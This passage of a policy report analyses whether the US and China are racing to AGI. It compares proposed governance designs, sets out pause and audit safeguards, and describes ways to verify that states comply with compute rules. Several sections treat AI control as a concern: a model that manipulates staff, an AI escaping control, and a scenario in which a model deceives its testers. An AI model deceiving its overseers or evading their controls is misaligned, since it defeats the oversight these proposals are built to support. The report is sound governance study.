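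Trump was unwilling to slow down. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.) He also said that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

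A government can reject regulation because it expects the rules to do more harm than good, without caring who reaches AGI first. If officials had forbidden a company to pause or ordered it to train faster, that would be much stronger evidence of a race, but no such order is publicly known.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes William Yang of the International Crisis Group, who says Democrats are also likely to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. If Congress adopted both Ansari's proposals and stricter chip controls, American development would slow while the contest with China over computing power became more bitter.

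Public evidence suggests that the US government is racing to adopt AI and trying to keep China behind, but has repeatedly prioritized other goals over reaching AGI sooner.

### What Beijing has asked for

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen leaders, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the next month the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can do many tasks. Always translating it as "AGI" can therefore make an industrial policy sound like part of a race to build AGI.

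Later documents put more emphasis on applying AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications and for self-reliance in chips and basic software. That August, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials could meet these targets with models far less capable than AGI.

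The Chinese government's known funding commitments also look small for an all-out race to AGI. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. Each of the largest American technology companies spent far more than that on equipment in a few months of 2026. A national chip fund set up in 2024 is much larger, at 344 billion yuan. Local governments and state banks provide further support, so the total is higher, but nobody outside the government knows how much of it goes to training frontier models.

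China's behaviour over chips is more revealing, because a government in a hurry to reach AGI would normally want every good chip it could get. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology firms to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In November 2026 Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

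There are other explanations for the missing orders. Chinese companies that could rent chips abroad had less need to import them, which is why Washington wrote the November rule. Beijing may also expect another American ban and see its own chips as the quickest route it can rely on. And Bessent had an interest in making American policy look successful. Even so, accepting weaker chips now to gain independence later suits a long contest better than a short race.

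Military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, fits an AGI race but has a simpler explanation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (CSET, 2025) examined nearly 3,000 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found many young private firms among the winners. This is good evidence that the military is adopting AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries, a goal that does not require AGI.

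The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets or that American officials would detain them. A government might take such precautions to guard a secret project or only to protect a valuable industry, and the researchers still worked for competing companies.

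### Why specialists disagree about China

William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET make the most detailed case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. In Chinese scientific papers and official plans, they find state support for several routes to AGI besides large language models, including AI modelled on the brain. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) describes how the city is putting AI into its industries and public services, where the systems can learn from the physical world. Hannas and his colleagues regard this as an alternative way to reach AGI. If they are right, the "AI Plus" targets are compatible with an AGI programme and may be part of one.

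Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. *Full Stack* (2025), a RAND study by Kyle Chan and colleagues, describes a Chinese policy that supports everything from chips to applications, largely to strengthen the economy.

Chinese companies complicate both readings. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company aims to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. China has developers who want to build AGI, but its government mostly asks them for useful products. The specialists could settle part of their disagreement by learning who gets China's scarcest chips. A government that cared most about adoption would spread them among companies serving customers, while one racing to AGI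 would give them to a few laboratories for training.

Hannas and his colleagues show that Chinese institutions take AGI seriously and have funded research on it. This does not show that Beijing is putting speed first, and its official targets and treatment of Nvidia's chips suggest that it isn't. Beijing's priorities could change quickly, since the state already has the means to direct its companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe that it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

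### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

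The incident channel would take a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely use would be when an AI agent broke into computers in either country. But each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. Chan's example was an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without slowing anyone's work on AGI.

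Before the November meeting, Bessent said the talks would also aim to share good methods of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The announced result was narrower. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A general who launched an attack and then let drones choose every target would keep the second promise but break the first.

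VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a formal session of the new dialogue.

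Even a clear and verified pledge of this kind would limit how armies use AI rather than how fast anyone develops it. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". An agreement to declare large training runs, or to let inspectors see them, would be much better evidence that the two governments were not racing.

Relations between the two armed forces have also improved. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not pursuing "the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Defence officials from the two countries met twice in November to discuss crises and unsafe encounters. Better relations make a race less likely to end in war, but they don't show that there is no race, since the United States and the Soviet Union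 kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning that describing AI as a race could be dangerous in itself, apart from the dangers of an actual race and of one side winning it. If leaders believe that the winner will dominate everyone else, they have less reason to share safety research or hold talks, and more reason to cut corners. Their rivals see this and respond in the same way. The description could then become true even if it was false at the start, much as the mistaken belief in a missile gap led to a missile buildup.

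Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the first part of this argument better than the second. In July 2025 the White House called its AI policy *Winning the Race*. Hegseth's memorandum goes directly from calling military AI a race to concluding that "speed wins", and then to waiving rules and accepting more risk. Hegseth at least used the idea of a race to justify those decisions, though he might have wanted to remove the rules anyway.

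*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI are too vague and distant for anyone to check, so they can sustain investment and excitement for years. It argues that they also create urgency and make acceleration look legitimate. This could explain why officials might act on a race they cannot observe. But the paper is theoretical and analyses statements by leading figures in the AGI industry, so it does not show that the hype changed any government's decisions.

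Chinese policy that responds to American words rather than American actions is harder to find. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China's drive for self-reliance in chips would make sense after four years of export controls even if no American official had spoken of a race. China also adopted its 2030 goal before most of the American race talk began. The two governments agreed to their dialogue while American officials were still using race language, so the language has not made talks impossible.

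A better test would compare internal documents from before and after a rival's speech or a new export control to see which of these events changed budgets and deadlines. Historians can do this for the Cold War because governments have opened many of their archives.

### What secrecy hides

Public documents may leave out the most important programmes. Hegseth's memorandum says that the Pentagon will also speed up special initiatives in classified annexes, so its plans may include AGI even though the public text does not mention it. The US government publishes the total budget of its intelligence agencies but few details, and Chinese military spending is even harder to examine. Officials in either country might have intelligence about the other that would change this assessment, though secret estimates have been badly wrong before.

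A government would probably struggle to hide a new state laboratory large enough to compete with the leading companies, for the reasons that Katzke and Futerman gave. It could more easily keep secret an agreement with an existing developer that gave officials early access to its models and a say in what it trains next, because the staff, chips and buildings would stay where they were.

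## Proposed institutions for governing state involvement

A secret agreement of that kind would change who controls AI without creating any new institution. Several writers have proposed more deliberate arrangements, which fall into six broad types.

| Design | Owner | Who directs it | Who may inspect it | Who benefits most | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalisation | Private shareholders | Company managers, under growing government control | Government officials | Shareholders, customers and the state | Officials refuse permission to train |
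| Single government project | The US government or its contractors | Project leaders, with an expert board ruling on safety | Internal auditors and an inspector general | The United States | Staff, the board or the president order a pause |
| Allied partnership | Member governments and companies | The US government, after consulting allies | Members, and later an international agency | Members, with the United States first | Washington halts it, or allies withdraw |
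| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | A company board, under the host country's rules | The host country's regulators | Shareholders, and the public through taxes | The host government forbids further training |
| International laboratory | Member states | A council of members | Member states | Members, and others if it publishes | The council votes to stop, or members stop paying |
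| Treaty limiting development | Existing owners | Existing developers, below an agreed limit | International inspectors | Everyone, if it prevents a disaster | The limit applies automatically |

### Control without ownership

Like The Cairo Review, the research organisation Convergence Analysis expects US government control over AI developers to grow in stages. Its paper *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) lists 13 sets of possible measures, each running from light to heavy. Officials could monitor a company by asking for data on its operations, then inspecting its work, then stationing permanent staff there, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. They could limit development, going as far as banning large training runs. They could also influence management, starting with advisers and ending with the appointment of executives.

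Cheng and Katzke doubt that the government will take full ownership. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI teams are closely tied to the rest of their business. Buying the companies would be extremely expensive, and seizing them would provoke huge legal and political resistance. Officials also tend to credit private competition for the American lead, and lighter measures would probably satisfy most of their security concerns.

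The main danger of this path is that the state could gain control of AI without anyone openly deciding that it should. Officials can justify each step by citing the latest emergency, and temporary powers can last. Cheng and Katzke cite as a precedent the government's takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the 2008 financial crisis, and both companies were still under government control 15 years later. Cheng and Katzke forecast this path rather than recommend it, so they do not defend it against this objection, but they list checks on the "military-industrial complex" as a subject for later research. A legislature could reduce the danger by giving every new power an end date.

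A financial crash could also lead to state ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors decide they have little value. A crash would make them much cheaper to buy, but Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 suggests that investors have not rejected that company. Democratic control would need detailed rules about who could stop a laboratory's work.

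### A single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed rules of this kind. She proposes seven safeguards, based partly on interviews with experts, meant to make a single US government project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the United States should have one.

The first proposal is a system for passing warnings up to the project's leaders. Technical staff would report to them at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used for a model had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Workers who disagreed with a safety decision could remain anonymous by having a representative argue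 their case before a panel.

The project would also need rules for pausing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever requested the pause would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a factory production line pull a cord to stop it. A saboteur could abuse the staff's power to halt training, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the risk may be worth taking, because an AI might escape control before a manager could review a request.

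Even without an emergency, work would stop before and after the main training, before staff used the model, and before the model gained access to new systems. At each of these checkpoints, the engineers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low.

A civilian board of technical experts would judge these safety cases. Congress would give the board the legal power to block the project, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve each new stage. It would rule only on technical safety, not on military or diplomatic strategy. In 1945, the committee that advised President Truman on atomic energy consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board's experts to have votes. Choosing them would be difficult, because many accomplished AI researchers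 know little about catastrophic risks.

The fourth safeguard is a pair of internal teams. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. This team would have no role in deciding which risks to accept, because estimators who also wanted to go ahead might be tempted to lower their estimates.

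An intelligence and planning division would track China's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. The division would also prepare for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of the model weights, and an attempted coup by people inside the project. If a long American pause is necessary, she recommends telling China, providing evidence of the danger if possible, and seeking a non-proliferation treaty.

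A sixth group, at a national laboratory, would develop ways to check that countries were obeying such a treaty. It would work outside the main project's strictest security so that foreign scientists could take part. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they jointly tested methods of measuring each other's nuclear explosions.

The last safeguard is a plan for AI that does AI research. The board would decide how much authority such systems could have and how much they could speed up the work. If they made research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a firm limit on the speedup.

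These safeguards would depend on the government they are supposed to restrain. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's appointments partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson years before his term ended. A president in a hurry to beat China could dismiss members of an AI safety board in the same way. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would probably delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than today's. She argues that a project should be prepared for that delay, but an unprepared president would have a strong reason to remove the rules.

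### An allied partnership

Including more governments might make the project harder for one president to misuse. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the leading AI and chip companies. In a pilot, the partnership would buy the next generation of chips in advance, build a secure computing centre in the United States and train one model there. If the pilot went well, the members would pay for a larger centre every year or two. Chipmakers could eventually give the partnership priority or exclusive access to buy their best chips, so other developers would have to join it or train smaller models.

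Belfield compares this with the F-35 fighter program, which the US government led and allies helped to pay for. Allies would share the cost and contribute things that America lacks, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories needed to make advanced chips. Their involvement could also make the project less frightening to China, because Washington would find it hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack without the plan leaking.

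Two further institutions would support the partnership. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set safety standards, monitor whether members followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. He also rejects a joint American and Chinese project, because the risk of spying would be too high. He answers critics who call the chip agreement hostile to China by arguing that export controls already exist and that his plan would at least give China a way to get them lifted.

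The allies' weak position is a more serious problem. The United States would consult them but make the final decisions itself. Britain and Canada helped with the Manhattan Project, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Belfield answers that allies could raise objections, leave, or take their chips and talent to a project of their own. However, he doubts that they could start their own project, since the East Asian allies rely on American military protection. Threatening to leave would also give allies much less leverage once the model was finished.

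The plan would also take time. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on a standard form of inspection until the early 1970s. The plan's starting point is also weaker than when Belfield finished the paper in September 2024, because he built on President Biden's safety rules, which Trump revoked four months later.

### Companies with shareholders around the world

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would keep AI development in companies but let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and countries might have to agree to a code for responsible AI before their citizens could buy the shares with more votes. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could stop a company from training more advanced models.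 In return, it would promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

Bostrom thinks a Chinese leader whose country owned part of an American developer would have a little less reason to race against or sabotage it. Company law is also better tested than the rules of any new AGI institution. The model would need little public money and could start at once, since existing companies already come fairly close to it, and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public has brought them closer.

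But foreign investors would have to trust the one government that could seize the company. Bostrom suggests writing the promise into treaties, putting some data centres abroad, and letting enough powerful people buy shares that they would defend the company. He also describes a shared off switch, in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and the data centres run only while enough of them keep sending approval. If 12 countries held keys and the centres needed five approvals, at least eight countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the centres down.

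These protections could make the system less secure. Every data centre abroad is another place to guard, and a hacker might attack the off switch. The switch is also meant to protect investors, so it would do little for safety unless the countries holding the keys could see the test results. Bostrom admits that ordinary regulation could be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He suggests placing officials inside the company or setting up a board to monitor it continuously, which would bring his model close to soft nationalisation.

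### An international laboratory

CERN is one model for an AI laboratory owned jointly by governments. Each of its 25 member states has one vote on its council, and its founding convention bars military work and requires it to make its results available. CERN has built its particle accelerators one at a time, so members could see how each performed before paying for a larger one. An AI laboratory like this could share costs and benefits more fairly than a national project, and other great powers might find it easier to accept.

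CERN has little to keep secret, however, whereas an AGI laboratory would have to protect its weights and methods while employing staff from many countries. Bostrom doubts that it could do this or keep up with companies. It also would not stop anyone else from building AGI unless its members agreed to close their own projects. He suggests that states willing to do that might accept his shareholder model instead, but concedes that they could be more willing to defer to a laboratory they ran together than to an American company.

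Political disputes can also break up a joint laboratory. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. If that happened to an AGI laboratory, the scientists who went home would take valuable knowledge with them.

A laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid many of these problems. It could develop tests and methods of control, publish them, and leave others to train frontier models. Rivals could cooperate on it more easily, but the laboratory would have no power to stop a dangerous project.

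### A treaty to halt or limit development

Some people think nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The following month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, published a draft agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and have inspectors monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

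These limits are very strict. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the ban would allow. Someone secretly running 16 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to reach the limit.

If nobody can control superintelligence, it does not matter much who builds it first, so rival countries have a reason to sign a treaty to stop training. A treaty would also remove the fear of being overtaken, if both sides trusted it. The Baruch Plan failed partly because either the United States or the Soviet Union would have had to give something up first. Two countries could avoid that problem by stopping training on the same day, but a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage, which the country behind might resent.

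Critics object that a state could cheat, and that better algorithms would let it build a dangerous model with less computing power. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. But inspectors would find it harder to detect such research than a large computing centre, so enforcing the restriction would mean monitoring what scientists study and publish. States would also have to agree on when researchers had shown superintelligence to be safe, and a country that was behind might refuse for as long as the freeze helped it.

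Cheng and Katzke thought in 2024 that the United States would not slow down without an agreement that included China. Trump's opposition at Shenzhen to "globalist regulation" suggests that such an agreement is not close. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government should still prepare for one, because both countries might change their minds after seeing evidence of danger, and by then it would be too late to start developing ways to check compliance.

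### How states could check compliance

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data centre would find no such physical trace of what its chips had been computing. They would have to combine several methods.

The simplest approach is to count chips. Belfield proposes giving every advanced AI chip a unique number and recording each sale in a registry. He thinks reports from Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre were missing, checking 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting it. But the registry would miss any chips that China made for itself.

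Timing a chip's replies could also help to verify its location. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the computer. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that used such delays to estimate a chip's location. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it could not yet be used to enforce a treaty.

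Governments can also require developers to report large training runs. The EU's AI Act does this for models on the European market trained with more than 10^25 operations, but its exemption for defence and national security could cover a military AGI project. The American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences that give officials information about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, but not about what American developers are training.

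To catch an unreported run, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Belfield describes the idea of sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with something else will not answer in time, so inspectors learn that it is in use without seeing the work. They could compare the results with the owner's reports and the site's electricity use, and visit occasionally to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

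Chips could also enforce rules directly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes RAND's work on chips that would stop working without a valid licence and on chips that could not connect into large clusters. RAND concluded that such mechanisms were possible but might take several years to develop and install. Another group is working on more flexible devices that could enforce whatever rules countries agreed on. It estimated that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concentrated work. Neither approach would affect the millions of chips already in use unless their owners added new equipment.

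In a 2025 RAND working paper, Mauricio Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about checking compliance. They describe six largely independent ways to do it, using security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to evade all six. But they warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

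At the end of 2026, governments can count many chips, find most large data centres and require companies within their borders to report training runs. But no reliable system lets two hostile governments confirm what is happening inside each other's data centres, and the United States and China have not agreed to try one.

### A dangerous model and a rival six months behind

Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model is deceiving its testers, and intelligence analysts think a foreign rival is six months behind. The comparison below of how the proposals would handle this case is original to this report. The proposals do not cover every step, so some entries are inferences from their rules.

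| Design | Who learns of it | Who can order a pause | What the rival can verify | Who could override the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalisation | Company staff, then any officials stationed there | Managers, or officials with power over training | Very little | Managers, perhaps under government pressure |
| Single government project | Technical staff, then auditors, the board and the president | Any technical worker briefly, the board or president for longer | Whatever evidence Washington shares | The board, or a president who replaces its members |
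| Allied partnership | Staff, then member governments | The US government | Edited safety reports and notices of training runs | The US government, at the risk of losing allies |
| Open Global Investment | Staff, then the board and host government | The board or host government, and perhaps countries with off-switch keys | What the company tells its shareholders | The board, unless the government forbids it |
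| International laboratory | Staff, then member states | The director or council | Almost everything if it is a member, little if it is not | The council, or a member that continues the work at home |
| Treaty limiting development | The developer, then inspectors | The treaty body, if the run is below the limit | Chip numbers, declared sites and inspectors' findings | A state that cheats or withdraws |

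Under the treaty, a model trained above the limit would already be illegal, so the case would arise only if someone had cheated or a smaller model proved unexpectedly dangerous. A country might withdraw from the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, a country could leave in half the time its rival needs to catch up.

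The estimate that the leader is six months ahead could decide what happens under the other designs. If the fault takes four months to fix, the leader can pause and still be two months ahead. But if the rival is only three months behind, the same pause would put the rival a month ahead. Officials who know this will be tempted to shorten the pause, and they may not know how long the repair will take. They should therefore ask the analysts how certain they are before deciding, which is easier if the analysts do not work for the project.

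The leader must also decide what to tell the rival. If it says nothing, the rival may go on to build a model with the same fault. If it announces a pause without proof, the rival may suspect a trick. Convincing proof might require showing what the model did, which could reveal how capable it is or how its developers trained it. An international laboratory with the rival as a member would largely avoid this problem. Under the other designs, a test prepared in advance could reduce it. Each side could run the test on its own model without handing over its weights.

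The single government project gives the largest number of people the power to start a pause, and on paper its board is hard to overrule. Soft nationalisation is the weakest arrangement for pausing, because neither managers nor officials clearly have the final say. Several of the single project's safeguards would work just as well in a private company.

### Safeguards under any owner

One proposal is to make a training run easier to stop than to restart. Suppose five people in separate organisations hold keys to a run, any one of them can pause it, and four must agree to resume. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and they judged independently, the chance of a wrong restart would be less than 1%. The drawback would be more false alarms. If each had a 10% chance of pausing a safe run by mistake, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did, so a pause by a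 single person should be short. Keyholders who all answered to the same president or chief executive would provide much less protection.

Auditors need security clearance, because otherwise a government can hide the most important facts by classifying them. They also need protection from the people they audit. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. For an American project, some auditors could come from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The outside auditors promised in the White House Accord have no legal backing.

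Legislators need enough information to ask good questions. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and they were told little. Congress could give a small committee its own technical staff with security clearances, and release money for each larger training run only after the committee had seen the safety case. It could also require a public version of each audit, leaving out details that would help a thief. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the department must publish those reports within 60 days, minus any parts that would endanger national security.

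Employees may notice a danger before any auditor does. American law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but an engineer who suspects a model is deceiving people may be unable to prove it. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The contractor law also doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, so a project under the NSA would need separate protection. Workers with secret information should have a lawful way to report it outside their chain of command, such as to a congressional committee, so that leaking isn't their only alternative to staying silent.

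Governments should also publish their rules for the military use of AI. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is public, so outsiders can compare it with what the armed forces do, but a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. A law would be harder to change, and could specify which decisions a person must make, who is responsible for them, and when officials may use AI to analyse data about their own citizens. Targets and technical methods could remain secret. If such a law had existed in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon would have had less to disagree about, and a less scrupulous supplier would have faced the same limits.
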